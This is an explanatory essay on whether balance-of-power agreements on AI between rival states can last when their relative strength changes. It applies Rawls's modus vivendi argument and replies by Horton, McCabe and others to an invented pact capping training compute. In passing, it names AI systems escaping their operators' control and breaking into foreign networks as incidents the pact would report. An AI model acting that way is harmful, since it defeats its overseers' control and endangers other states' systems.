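# Can AI agreements between rival powers last when their relative strength changes? The instability objection to balance-of-power pacts

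## What a balance-of-power agreement is, and why AI raises the question

A balance-of-power agreement is one that rivals keep because, given their current relative strength, each expects that the other's response to a violation would leave it worse off than complying. The parties need not trust each other or think the terms are fair. Many truces and arms treaties are at least partly of this kind.

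The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) thought agreements of this sort were inherently flawed because they last only as long as the balance of power does. He was writing about citizens of a democracy, who disagree over religion and morality, but his objection applies readily to rival states. It looks especially serious for states at the frontier of artificial intelligence, whose relative strength may change within months. Such states have begun to make agreements about AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported one of these in September, a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Researchers have drafted far stricter agreements.

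### Modus vivendi, power shifts and overlapping consensus

In political theory, a *modus vivendi* (Latin for "way of living") is an arrangement that rivals accept as a way to live together peacefully, though none of them thinks it the best or the right one. Horton (2018), who defends the idea in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, allows the parties to accept it out of a mixture of self-interest, general prudence and whatever moral principles they happen to share. He rules out only acceptance under serious direct threats, because a peace that rests on those is tyranny. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, used the term more narrowly, for an agreement that rests on self-interest or group interest alone and so depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

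Suppose two neighbours share a driveway, and each lets the other's car through only because either of them could block the way. Their arrangement is a balance-of-power agreement, and a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. If they also value a quiet street and think that people should keep their word, the arrangement is still a modus vivendi in Horton's wider sense, but the balance is no longer their only reason to keep it. Now suppose one of them opens a second gate at the back, so that he can block the driveway and still get out, while his neighbour can't. This is a power shift, which means a change in what each party could obtain if the agreement broke down.

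A power shift is a change in rivals' relative strength, and progress does not always cause one. If two rival states both double their computing power in a year, their relative strength may stay the same. If one of them loses its supply of chips, the balance shifts, even though that state's existing AI systems work as well as before. Expecting a shift can also matter, because a state that expects to become weaker may attack, sabotage or cheat while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive action.

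The most extreme lead is a decisive advantage, which leaves the other side unable to resist or punish. A state with a modest lead still has reason to bargain because its rival can hurt it. A decisive advantage removes that fear, though the state may have other reasons to bargain. Much of the worry about AI agreements depends on whether a lead in AI could ever be this large, which is an open question.

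Rawls's alternative to the modus vivendi was the overlapping consensus, an agreement on shared principles that each party supports for its own moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates it with the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 grounded the right to religious freedom in the Catholic understanding of human dignity. An atheist can defend the same right on different grounds. Neither the Catholic nor the atheist has a reason to drop the principle when their own group grows stronger. Rawls called this "stability for the right reasons", meaning that it comes from the parties' moral commitment and not from a balance of forces.

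### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easily confused. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish them for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) describes the sociological question as why people put up with others' power over them, and the normative question as whether they should. A pact between states is normatively legitimate if it has an actual claim to respect and compliance, and sociologically legitimate if those subject to it regard it as rightful.

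Sociological and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other. A tennis club chairman who secretly stuffed the ballot box, and whose unsuspecting members follow his rulings, has sociological legitimacy but no normative legitimacy. A properly appointed supply teacher whose class refuses to recognise her authority has normative legitimacy but very little sociological legitimacy.

Belief in an arrangement can also help make it stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the German sociologist Max Weber thought that faith in a social order leads to more stable behaviour than the pursuit of self-interest does. Buchanan and Keohane argue more cautiously that support based on moral reasons may be more stable, because interests change with circumstances and threats are not always credible. Neither claim settles whether a pact deserves compliance,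 since it might deserve compliance even if few people believe in it, or last for decades without deserving any.

### States A and B

In an invented case, A and B are the two leading AI powers, that is, states that have or can command AI systems at or near the frontier of capability. Each distrusts the other's political values and doesn't expect them to change. A is slightly ahead. They sign a pact with two terms: neither will train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and each will promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, such as a system escaping its operators' control and breaking into foreign networks.

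Real proposals contain similar caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above set thresholds and require any state that discovers such a run to report and halt it. It cites as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a similar cap in a pact between the NATO states and China, and assumes that the leading American models are about seven months ahead of the Chinese ones. A's lead over B could be similar.

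Both states gain from the pact because each lowers the risk that the other will hastily build a system that nobody can control and that endangers them both. A no longer has to fear that B will overtake it simply by doing a bigger training run, and B no longer has to fear that A will use larger runs to get too far ahead to catch. The warnings are useful because an unexplained break-in by an AI system looks just like a deliberate attack, and a government that thinks it is under attack may hit back.

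Each could also gain by breaking the pact. A could train above the cap and turn its slight lead into a large one, perhaps a decisive one. B could do the same in secret and overtake A while A keeps to the cap. Either could hide an incident to avoid revealing a weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways the United States and China might check on each other, is mainly concerned with secret cheating. It aims for verification and enforcement that would make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by slowing a prohibited training run more than a hundredfold. But detection alone does little to stop a state that has grown strong enough to break the pact openly.

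A made-up example shows why strength matters. Suppose that when states A and B sign the pact, each values it at 10 and expects to get 6 from breaking it, after the other retaliates. Both comply. A year later, A's engineers find a method that would make training runs above the cap far more useful, and breaking the pact would now bring A 12. A no longer has a reason to comply, even though nobody has cheated and the text hasn't changed. If B sees this coming, it no longer values the pact at 10 either. If it expects to be left with 3 once A breaks the pact, breaking it first to get 6 becomes attractive. A might promise never to use its new strength, but B has little reason to believe it. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot make its present promises believable.

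One state can pull ahead even while both comply with the cap on computing power because, as Finke points out, better training data and algorithms keep improving AI systems. A state that decided to break out might also be able to build quickly. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. The penalties may also be weak. Finke assumes that no signatory can halt another's AI development, which leaves the loss of reputation as the main reason to comply. Reputation matters most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, which Finke regards as uncertain. A state with a decisive advantage might neither need such trade nor fear punishment.

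The two-state case leaves out other countries, which could stay outside the pact and catch up, and private companies, which have money at stake in whether the cap holds. But it is enough to state the objection.

### The objection and three answers

According to the instability objection, A and B comply with their pact only because neither would gain by breaking it at their present strengths. AI may change those strengths within months, and whichever side then expects to do better without the pact will have no reason to keep it. The pact therefore lasts only as long as the balance of power, so neither state can safely rely on it against longer-lasting dangers.

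One answer is to deny that such pacts are unstable. A and B may have signed out of self-interest, but over the years their officials develop habits, common procedures and some attachment to their government's word, so they still have some reason to comply when relative strength changes. Self-interest may also be more durable than the objection supposes, because a state that is ahead this year may be behind next year and will then want the protection of the cap. How well this answer works depends on the size of the shift, since a state that expects never to need protection again does not have that self-interested reason to comply.

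A more modest answer concedes that a balance of power is fragile on its own but holds that states can strengthen it with additional terms. A and B might inspect each other's data centres, revise the cap at fixed intervals as the technology changes, or require several months' notice of withdrawal. On this view, instability is a design fault that better terms could correct. But each added term is another promise that the stronger side could break along with the rest. Defenders of this answer have to show why the added terms would survive a shift in power that the original agreement would not.

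One could also accept that the pact is unstable but deny that this matters. Finke observes that most proposals to limit AI development already expect the limits to end, because broad restrictions would forgo the technology's benefits. If the pact holds for five years and A and B use that time for safety research, it may have served its purpose by the time it fails. But Finke warns that developers who expect a time limit to run out could spend the last stretch preparing for a burst of development, and rivals who expect a pact to collapse have the same motive. That leaves the normative question of whether both sides ought to honor a pact they expect to outgrow while it lasts.

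These answers call for different kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can test whether the objection's conclusion follows from its premises, and it is the main way to decide whether a short-lived pact can be legitimate. It cannot predict what governments will do, and Horton holds that abstract reasoning cannot settle whether a modus vivendi is achievable in a given situation. Theories of international relations give reasons to expect states to keep or break their word, but they disagree about which to expect. Formal models treat states as calculating players and can show how large and how sudden a shift has to be before a self-interested party defects. They can therefore help assess both the denial of instability and the hope of curing it by design, though only for states that resemble the players. In experiments, researchers can change the balance of power and hold everything else fixed,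 but the people they study play for small stakes. Statistics on wars and treaties concern real states, but it is hard to separate the effect of a power shift from the effect of whatever caused it. Case histories of arms agreements can show what officials did when the balance moved and whether the treaty's terms slowed them down, although there are only a handful of cases and they involve technologies that changed more slowly. Measurements of AI capability are relevant to all three answers because they indicate how fast A and B might change places, but a lead on a test is not yet an ability to coerce anyone. The texts of actual and proposed AI pacts show which safeguards their drafters thought of, but most of these pacts are too new or too hypothetical to show whether the safeguards work.

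## Rawls's argument that a modus vivendi is unstable

Rawls expected some readers to complain that his overlapping consensus was only a modus vivendi, a truce between groups that had given up on real political community. To show how a truce differs from a consensus, he described a treaty between two states, though he was not setting out to criticise treaties. The passage comes from his 1987 article, and *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005) repeats it in nearly the same words.

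### The treaty and the two faiths

The two states in the example have conflicting interests. Both are prudent, so they look for terms at what Rawls calls an equilibrium point, where neither side would benefit from violating the treaty and both know it. Each state then complies because doing so serves its national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is still willing to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

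Since these states care about their reputations, they will cheat only if conditions change enough for the gain to outweigh the damage to their reputation. The treaty also depends on what each side knows. If states A and B hide their best AI systems from each other, B might wrongly conclude that A is about to profit from breaking the treaty, even though their strengths are still level.

Rawls then turned to Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They could accept toleration only as a modus vivendi, because whichever faith became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other. In Rawls's terms, their toleration lacked stability with respect to the distribution of power.

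The two states in the treaty example are selfish, but a Catholic ruler who persecuted Protestants might sincerely have believed that he was doing right. His moral convictions gave him no reason to tolerate heretics. A morally serious government can therefore be as unreliable a partner as a cynical one. If A's leaders believe they have a duty to spread democracy, a decisive advantage in AI would give them what they regard as a moral reason to break the pact.

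Rawls contrasts both cases with a society that contains three views. One is a religion whose own doctrine supports freedom of faith, another is a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and the third treats the political values of a just democracy as sufficient in themselves. Adherents of all three support the same principles of justice on moral grounds, and Rawls claims that they would continue to do so if their own view became dominant.

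### The argument in steps

Rawls did not number his premises, and he left some of them unstated. The argument can be rebuilt as follows.

1. Each party keeps the agreement only because, at present strengths, violating it would cost more than it would gain. (Empirical)
2. Each party will pursue its goals at the other's expense if that becomes advantageous. (Empirical)
3. A large enough change in relative strength would make violation advantageous for one of them. (Empirical)
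4. So the agreement would not survive such a change. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Such a change will come sooner or later. (Empirical, and unstated)
6. So the agreement will end. (From 4 and 5)
7. People who share political institutions should support them because they are just, and not merely because they are too weak to overturn them. (Moral)
8. So an agreement that its parties keep only out of self-interest is a defective basis for shared institutions, however long it lasts. (From 1 and 7)

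Rawls's conclusion about the two faiths goes only as far as step 4, which is about what would happen if power shifted. A pact can lack stability with respect to the distribution of power and still last for generations because the distribution never changes much. To predict that a pact will end, one also has to show that a large enough shift will happen while the pact is in force.

Rawls offers little evidence for his premises about motives and only describes two states that behave as the premises say. Horton objects that Rawls made modus vivendi look fragile by defining it so narrowly, and some formal theorists argue that self-interested parties can keep complying as the balance of power shifts. Elsewhere in the same article, Rawls says that allegiance to institutions may rest partly on custom, long-term interest and a desire to do what others expect. If so, few real agreements will fit premise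 1 exactly, and the argument applies to them only to the extent that they depend on the balance of power.

The moral premise is different, because no record of compliance could refute it. If every citizen obeyed a constitution for three hundred years, but only because a revolt would have failed, Rawls would still think it lacked the right kind of support. Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, quotes his view that stability requires "sufficient motivation of the appropriate kind", which for citizens means a desire to act justly.

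Moral support may also be less durable than Rawls suggests. He says that holders of the three views will go on supporting the shared principles through shifts in power as long as they do not revise their views. But he also treats survival through such shifts as the test of whether people support the principles for their own sake. By this test, a consensus that collapsed when one group became dominant would never have been an overlapping consensus. His claim is therefore close to true by definition, which makes it weak evidence that moral commitments last.

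Young argues that agreements based on shared moral principles may not last either. If some citizens hold part of their religion more strongly than they hold the shared principles, a gain in power could persuade them that they are morally obliged to impose that religion on everyone. Rawls thought this unlikely but, as Young points out, conceded that it was possible. The objection doesn't show that a modus vivendi is stable, but it does mean that the stability of a moral agreement can't be assumed.

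### Three claims about instability

People who call a balance-of-power pact unstable may mean that it ends when power shifts, that it ends beforehand because someone sees the shift coming, or that it is defective even if it never ends. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Rawls argued that a pact ends when power shifts. The earlier example of A's new training method illustrates this claim. It would be false if self-interested states usually kept their agreements through such shifts.

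In the treaty passage, the states respond to conditions that have already changed, and Rawls does not claim there that pacts end in anticipation of a change. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019) makes a version of that claim in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Pogge. In her example, a country called Haplessburg joins a modus vivendi because it lacks natural resources and wants protection from attack. Membership gradually weakens it until it is too weak to leave safely. A country that foresees this may go to war early, while it still has some chance of securing itself, and its stronger partners may attack first to prevent that.

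This is more worrying for A and B than a breakdown after a shift in power, because an expected shift could destroy their pact even if the shift never came. But it requires three assumptions that Rawls's argument does not: that B foresees its decline, that B has something to gain by acting now, and that A cannot make a promise B would believe.

Finally, suppose A and B stay equally powerful for fifty years and neither breaks the cap. Both predictions of collapse would be wrong, but someone could still object that the two states kept the pact for the wrong reasons. Rawls thought such reasons do damage even while an agreement holds. He wrote that when citizens refuse to treat basic rights as settled, they show everyone that they are ready to reopen old conflicts as soon as they have the upper hand, which makes public life more insecure and hostile.

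The worry about reopening old conflicts applies fairly well to rival states. The moral premise applies less easily, because it concerns people who live under the same laws and can use the state's power against each other, and A and B have no common legislature or police. Rawls described it as wise and prudent for states to negotiate an equilibrium point, and nothing in the passage implies that they owe each other more. A moral objection to a stable pact between A and B therefore needs a further argument about what states owe each other.

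### From modus vivendi to overlapping consensus

Rawls thought a modus vivendi could turn into something better. In the 1987 article, groups first accept liberal principles reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil conflict, and then gradually move to an overlapping consensus. Rawls later added a stage in between, called constitutional consensus. At this stage people accept basic political rights and democratic procedures as principles, not just as the terms of a truce, but they don't yet share the deeper ideas about citizens and society that would justify them. An overlapping consensus includes those ideas and covers more of society's main institutions.

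Rawls's explanation for this change in reasons starts from the fact that most people's religious and moral beliefs are loosely organised. People can come to value a working constitution without first deriving it from their religion. If they later notice a conflict between the two, they may well adjust their religious beliefs. For example, sixteenth-century believers who thought that heretics were damned might have found this harder to believe of neighbours they had dealt with fairly for decades.

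Liberal institutions fix basic rights, which takes the most dangerous questions out of everyday politics. They also encourage people to argue from evidence and common sense that others can check, and they reward fairness and a willingness to compromise. When people see others deliberately doing their part, they become more willing to do their own, and their trust grows the longer cooperation succeeds.

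This process is slow. Rawls wrote of change "gradually over generations", and the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom only in 1965, more than four centuries after the Reformation began. If the balance between A and B shifts within months, their officials will have little time to acquire new loyalties before the first serious test.

The long wait also creates a difficulty for Rawls's position. A modus vivendi must last for generations to produce the trust that eventually replaces it. So at least some of these arrangements must be fairly durable, perhaps because power stays divided or because habit and custom help sustain them early on. Rawls can accept this, since he claims only that they are vulnerable to shifts in power. But it counts against anyone who cites him to show that pacts based on self-interest soon collapse.

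Rawls's account also depends on its starting point. People initially accept liberal principles for self-interested reasons, but the institutions they live under already satisfy those principles, so the agreement is worth becoming attached to. A cap on training runs doesn't guarantee anyone's rights, and engineers may come to see it as an arbitrary number. The two states' practice of warning each other about AI incidents seems more likely to inspire attachment, because each warning visibly shows good faith. However, Rawls described how citizens change, and governments may not change in the same way.

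### Stability in The Law of Peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) distinguished two kinds of stability in relations between societies: stability for the right reasons and stability as a balance of forces. He thought some societies could achieve the first kind with one another, and he called them "peoples" to set them apart from states as traditionally conceived. A people has interests but pursues them in ways compatible with equal respect for other peoples. Without such restraint, he wrote, peace between states is at best a modus vivendi.

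Liberal peoples and decent peoples both qualify. Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not democracies, but they have no aggressive aims, respect human rights and give their members a substantial role in political decisions, for instance through groups the government must consult. Both kinds would accept the same basic rules, including keeping treaties and fighting only in self-defence. If they follow these rules for some time and can see that others mean to follow them too, they come to trust one another and to treat the rules as an ideal of conduct. Rawls calls this process moral learning, and it parallels the way citizens become attached to a just constitution.

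Rawls accepted that history had to confirm this. His main evidence was that firmly established liberal democracies had not fought one another since 1800, which he thought was as close to a simple regularity as anything known about international relations. He explained that such societies are satisfied because they can get the goods they lack through trade, have no state religion to impose, and don't seek glory in ruling others.

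This evidence is only partly relevant to an AI pact. Two democracies could break a cap on training runs without ever going to war, so peace between them doesn't show that they would keep the cap. The record also doesn't cover decent peoples, whom Rawls illustrated with an invented Muslim country, Kazanistan. Finally, Rawls said that peace among liberal peoples would be stable as their relative success changed, but by success he meant achieving justice, a rich civic culture and a decent standard of living. He expressly excluded military prowess, the kind of success A and B worry about most.

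McKittrick-Sweitzer doubts that even a society of liberal and decent peoples would be stable. Rawls's rules require peoples to help societies that cannot yet establish decent institutions, but do little to stop severe inequalities from developing between peoples that already have such institutions. A much stronger people could then impose unfair terms on a weaker one, and their relationship would decline into a modus vivendi. She proposes letting other peoples intervene against unfair terms and giving ordinary citizens a larger role in international deliberation. If she is right, an AI lead could strain agreements between allies as well as enemies.

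Three other kinds of country are outside this society. Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples. Burdened societies face historical, social or economic circumstances that make decent institutions very hard to establish. Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions. Rawls did not expect moral learning to restrain outlaw states, and said well-ordered peoples would need new institutions to constrain them. Following the French political thinker Raymond Aron, he warned that one powerful state bent on expansion is enough to keep the cycle of war going.

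### Where an authoritarian AI power would fall

Suppose A is a liberal democracy and B is an authoritarian state, which is roughly the pairing in Finke's proposed pact between the NATO states and China. On Rawls's theory, how much moral commitment A can expect from B depends on which kind of society B is.

B could be a decent people. Rawls doesn't require such a people to hold elections, so one-party rule would not automatically disqualify B. To qualify, B would need to have no aggressive aims towards its neighbours, protect life, property and a reasonable degree of religious freedom, consult its citizens through recognised groups, and give dissenters a fair hearing. A government that used AI to identify and silence its critics would not meet the last requirement.

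If B respects human rights and leaves its neighbours alone but does not consult its people, it is what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism. A government of technocrats who provide safety and prosperity but regard political participation as a nuisance might fit this description. B would then be outside the society of peoples, though it might have no wish to attack anyone. It could be a reliable treaty partner, but Rawls's account of moral learning covers only liberal and decent peoples, so the account gives A no particular reason to expect B to be reliable.

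B most clearly counts as an outlaw state if it is willing to wage war for its own advantage, but, as McKittrick-Sweitzer notes, Rawls also mentions outlaw states that are peaceful abroad and violate human rights at home. A government that persecuted a religious minority could be an outlaw state while observing every treaty it had signed. This makes the category rather broad for an AI pact, since A mostly needs to know how B behaves towards other states.

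The remaining classification, that B is a burdened society, is the least plausible, because a state that can train frontier AI systems has money, skilled people and a functioning administration. One could still argue that a history of invasion or civil war has left B unable to build decent institutions.

Calling B an outlaw state could weaken the pact. According to McKittrick-Sweitzer, Rawls's theory allows well-ordered peoples to respond to human rights violations with sanctions and, in the worst cases, military force. If A's leaders accept the theory and B's leaders know they do, B has reason to fear that A will intervene if it gains a decisive advantage. A would then resemble the sixteenth-century ruler who tolerates heretics only until he is strong enough to suppress them, which he considers his duty.

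A may not qualify as one of Rawls's peoples either. Rawls tied lasting peace to demanding domestic conditions, including fair educational opportunity, a decent distribution of income, basic health care for all and public financing of elections. He acknowledged that actual democracies fall short and have often intervened covertly in weaker countries. B could reasonably ask whether A behaves like one of his peoples or like an ordinary state.

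### The premises applied to A and B

The premise that each side complies only because of the balance of power is not quite true of A and B. Each also wants to avoid building a system that nobody can control, and even a state that is far ahead has that reason for caution. Rawls tends to treat self-interest and a balance of forces as the same thing, but some self-interested reasons remain after power shifts. It is uncertain how much this helps the pact. If A's leaders become confident that they can train larger systems safely on their own, their fear of accidents will no longer give them a reason to respect the cap.

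A state's willingness to exploit an advantage depends on its government. Since A and B distrust each other, each will probably plan as if the other would exploit one. A shift in power could make it worthwhile to violate one term but not another, depending on the size of the shift. If A grew strong enough to no longer need the cap, it might still want B's warnings about escaped AI systems, so the cap could fail while the warnings continued.

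The assumption that a large shift in relative strength will come is more plausible for AI than for most technologies, though it depends on how fast the two states are advancing relative to each other. If the shift comes within a few years, they will not have had time for anything like the change of heart that Rawls described.

The remaining premise is the moral one. If B is a decent people, A can reasonably hope for an agreement that both eventually keep on principle. If B is an outlaw state, A's realistic options are a modus vivendi or no agreement. Rawls's argument gives A a reason not to rely on the modus vivendi for too long, but no reason to prefer no agreement.

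## Replies from Horton, McCabe and other defenders of modus vivendi

Horton replies to Rawls that actual settlements usually rest on much more than self-interest, so the charge of instability does not apply to most of them. The philosophers David McCabe and John Gray also defend the modus vivendi, on different grounds. All three write mainly about people who live under one government, whereas A and B do not share a government.

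### Horton's account of what holds a settlement together

According to Horton, each party to a modus vivendi gives up something it wanted and gets something in return, and the sacrifices need not be equal. The parties may also have different reasons for accepting it. In the pact between A and B, A's generals might want the cap because it stops B from overtaking them, its scientists might fear losing control of a larger system, and its diplomats might want other countries to trust their government's word. If A pulls ahead, the generals lose their reason for supporting the cap, but the scientists and diplomats still have theirs.

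Mixed motives let a pact survive larger shifts in power, but a large enough shift would still end it unless a government refuses to break its word whatever the gain. In the earlier example, a new training method raised the value to A of breaking the pact to 12, while keeping it was worth 10. If A's government also dislikes breaking its word and counts doing so as a loss of 3, breaking the pact is worth only 9, so A complies. If the new method had raised the value of breaking the pact to 40, A would break it despite that loss.

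Horton is mainly interested in constitutions and other basic political institutions. He describes a modus vivendi as an ongoing commitment embodied in procedures and practices, rather than a one-off settlement of a particular dispute. Its terms usually change as circumstances do, and a party that wants different terms generally seeks them by working within the existing ones. This partly answers Rawls, because a party that has grown stronger may ask for a better deal without abandoning the old one. After its discovery, for example, A could propose a new cap and offer B something in exchange.

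Settlements can also become entrenched. Horton sees political institutions as an accumulation of past bargains that reflect old conflicts and balances of power. Over time, people develop ways of interpreting and judging these institutions that have "an at least partly independent life". Two communities might agree to share power because neither can govern alone. Twenty years later, a politician who wants to end the arrangement has to argue with people who now see power-sharing as the proper way to govern. One of Horton's model cases is the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which set up power-sharing in Northern Ireland.

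According to the political theorist Peter Jones, Horton rejects Rawls's charge of instability mainly because the parties come to regard their arrangement as legitimate and experience its benefits. Gentile (2018) reports in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy* that Horton nevertheless thinks a modus vivendi is less stable than Rawls's ideal of an overlapping consensus, and that he thinks this reflects the political circumstances that produce it.

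### Acceptance and legitimacy

No constitution wins everyone's agreement, so Horton needs a notion of acceptance weaker than signing a contract. For him, people accept a political order partly by seeing themselves, perhaps reluctantly, as members of it and acknowledging the right of its institutions to make binding decisions. Their conduct also counts, so someone who takes part in ordinary politics, claims the available benefits and uses the courts is normally a party to the arrangement, whatever their private reservations. Horton concedes that no modus vivendi exists with people who clearly refuse to be part of it.

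States can show acceptance through conduct too. B might report its training runs, warn A about incidents and bring complaints to a joint committee. But a state might hide a training run that exceeds the cap, whereas a citizen's dealings with courts and tax offices are fairly easy to observe. Even honest compliance is weak evidence of what a state will do after a power shift. Rawls's two self-interested states also comply while their treaty serves their interests, so until the balance changes they look just like states that have come to accept the treaty.

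For Horton, a legitimate regime is one that has a claim on its subjects' allegiance. They may campaign against its laws, but should do so in ways the system allows and without rebelling. He argues that people acknowledge a government because it meets their society's criteria for judging governments, and he denies that consent creates the claim to allegiance. As a British citizen, Horton recognises governments he dislikes because they were properly elected. In a mainly Muslim society, Islamic ideas may supply some of the criteria.

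Horton follows the political theorist David Beetham, who held that a state is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply because they believe it is legitimate. People can therefore be wrong about whether their state is legitimate, as the tennis club's members were about their chairman. They can also question the criteria for legitimacy and change them.

If A's government regarded the pact as legitimate in this sense, it would have a reason to comply that did not depend on B's strength, and a reason to seek changes by negotiation. But A and B have no common constitution and perhaps few shared beliefs about what makes power rightful. The best candidates for shared criteria are ordinary diplomatic rules, such as the rule that a treaty binds the governments that signed it. These rules are fairly minimal, but they already exist.

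### Serious direct threats

Horton rules out serious direct threats, by which he means threats that are fundamentally coercive in intent. He admits that there are considerable grey areas. For armed rivals, the exclusion could be very broad, since each side always knows what the other's weapons can do.

If A warns B that it will bomb B's data centres unless B signs, the result is clearly not a modus vivendi. McKittrick-Sweitzer describes a similar case, in which an aggressive state threatens to invade its neighbour unless the neighbour hands over natural resources for nothing. But A and B might instead sign because both fear a system that nobody can control, with each saying that it will resume large training runs if the other does. They are then threatening only to stop cooperating, and neither is using the threat to dictate terms. Horton's exclusion does not seem to apply to this pact.

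A harder case is a pact that each side keeps only because the other would answer a violation with a missile strike or a crippling cyberattack. These threats are serious and direct, but also mutual, and both sides may want them as protection for a deal they both value. Horton contrasts a modus vivendi with a peace that rests solely on violence, or the threat of it, by a much more powerful party. A and B are nearly equal, so their pact doesn't fit that description. But if fear is their only reason to comply, Horton's reply to Rawls does little to defend their pact, because it depends on the parties having other reasons.

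On Horton's definition, a power shift could also turn a modus vivendi into domination without anyone breaking its terms. Suppose A gains a decisive advantage but keeps the pact because it limits B, and B complies only because A would otherwise crush it. The pact and the peace would both survive, so someone who counted only violations would record the pact as a success.

Very unequal power does not always have this result. Jones suggests that some of the present arrangements between indigenous peoples and the descendants of settlers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand could count as a modus vivendi. The stronger side must have accepted them for reasons other than fear of retaliation. But these arrangements came only after settlers had fought, suppressed and often killed indigenous people in large numbers, which is the kind of treatment B wants a pact to prevent.

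### Jones's objections to Horton

Jones thinks Horton is right to stress compromise and circumstance, but has several doubts about the theory, including one about the moral beliefs that are supposed to help hold a settlement together. These beliefs help only if they favour the settlement, and Jones points out that conflicting beliefs are often harder to reconcile than conflicting preferences. Two states can set a limit on computing power midway between their proposals, but there is no obvious midpoint between democracy and one-party rule. If A's leaders think B's government is evil, their moral convictions may make them more willing to break the pact. A and B might therefore do better to keep their wider political quarrel out of the text.

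Jones also finds Horton's notion of legitimacy ambiguous. Horton ties legitimacy closely to what a population believes, which suggests the sociological sense, yet he insists that it is inherently normative. If legitimacy matters only because it helps to keep the peace, repression may sometimes keep the peace better, and Jones points to the conflicts that followed the end of communist rule in Yugoslavia and the fall of Saddam Hussein in Iraq. If legitimacy matters for its own sake, Horton's theory contains a stronger moral requirement than he seems to want. The ambiguity matters less for predicting whether a pact will last than for deciding whether its parties ought to comply.

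Another objection, which bears directly on stability, is that once all the parties see their arrangement as legitimate, it no longer obviously differs from Rawls's consensus. Horton answers that legitimacy is less demanding than justice, so people can regard an arrangement as legitimate and still think it second best. But Jones doubts that this describes countries such as Britain, Denmark, Germany and the United States, where most people seem to support the basic political system more fully than the parties to a modus vivendi would.

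If Jones is right, the most durable examples may not help Horton's case. These countries may be stable because they have moved beyond a modus vivendi, as Rawls said a society could. Horton might answer that their institutions still came from historical compromises, even if people have become content with them. That may be true, but the origin of an institution does not explain why people support it today.

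### McCabe and Gray

McCabe wants to justify the liberal state to citizens who do not hold liberal values, such as a devout believer who would prefer the state to promote her religion. Under what he calls modus vivendi liberalism, she gives up that hope and lets others live by their own ideals. In return, the state protects her freedom and does not impose anyone else's ideals on her children. A critical reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a gamble on citizens' tolerance and finds it little more than a restatement of classic liberalism.

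The believer might accept the deal because, as Gentile explains, she sees the modern state as a fact she cannot change, or as a means to other things she values. McCabe also assumes a minimal moral commitment, that everyone's interests matter equally. He concedes that such a compromise may be less stable than one based on shared principles, but he thinks it still succeeds as a justification because each citizen has good reasons of her own to accept it. He also grants that the case for it depends on conditions that do not hold everywhere and nobody can guarantee.

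McCabe thus concedes more to Rawls than Horton does, because he accepts some instability in order to include people whom Rawls's consensus leaves out. Other defenses of modus vivendi make the same concession, including *Instability and modus vivendi*. In *The limits of modus vivendi liberalism* (2010), McCabe also acknowledges that his theory manages moral conflict without resolving it, and so will disappoint people who hoped that philosophy would reconcile them to their society.

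According to the same review, he does favour strengthening support for the state through compulsory education in civic virtues, including concern for the public good and tolerance of other ways of life. But he would not let the state restrict its citizens' freedom merely to ensure its own survival, which he compares to destroying a village to save it.

Gentile doubts that citizens with illiberal views would freely go on supporting a liberal state. McCabe's answer depends on their belief in moral equality. Gentile objects that if they believe in equality only because their present institutions treat them as equals, the belief is a weak defence of those institutions, and that if it is a universal moral principle, McCabe has brought back the kind of moral foundation that realists hoped to do without. Such a foundation might make the arrangement more stable, but in roughly the way Rawls recommended.

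Gray bases modus vivendi on value pluralism, the theory that there are many genuine goods, that they often conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. It follows that several quite different ways of life and kinds of government can be good. Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* explains that Gray finds two philosophies within liberalism. One, represented by thinkers such as Locke, Kant and Rawls, values toleration as a route to eventual agreement. The other, which Gray traces to Hobbes, Hume and Isaiah Berlin, values it as a condition of peace between people who will go on living differently.

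Value pluralism could make a pact more stable if the parties believed it. A leader who thought that several political systems could be good would have less reason to use an AI lead to impose his own. But many people reject value pluralism, and Horton does not want his theory to depend on it. Jones explains that Horton sees it as one more disputed view that a modus vivendi has to accommodate. In *The case for modus vivendi liberalism*, McCabe (2010) treats pluralism as an important truth but agrees that it cannot win over the citizens whom liberals most need to persuade.

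Horton also differs from McCabe in not requiring a modus vivendi to be liberal. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism* (2018) argues that Gray's approach leads to a similar result whether or not liberals like it, since liberal government can no longer claim a privileged moral position over other kinds. Horton's version suits a pact between a democracy and an authoritarian state because neither A nor B has to adopt the other's political principles.

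### Whether a moral consensus is fragile too

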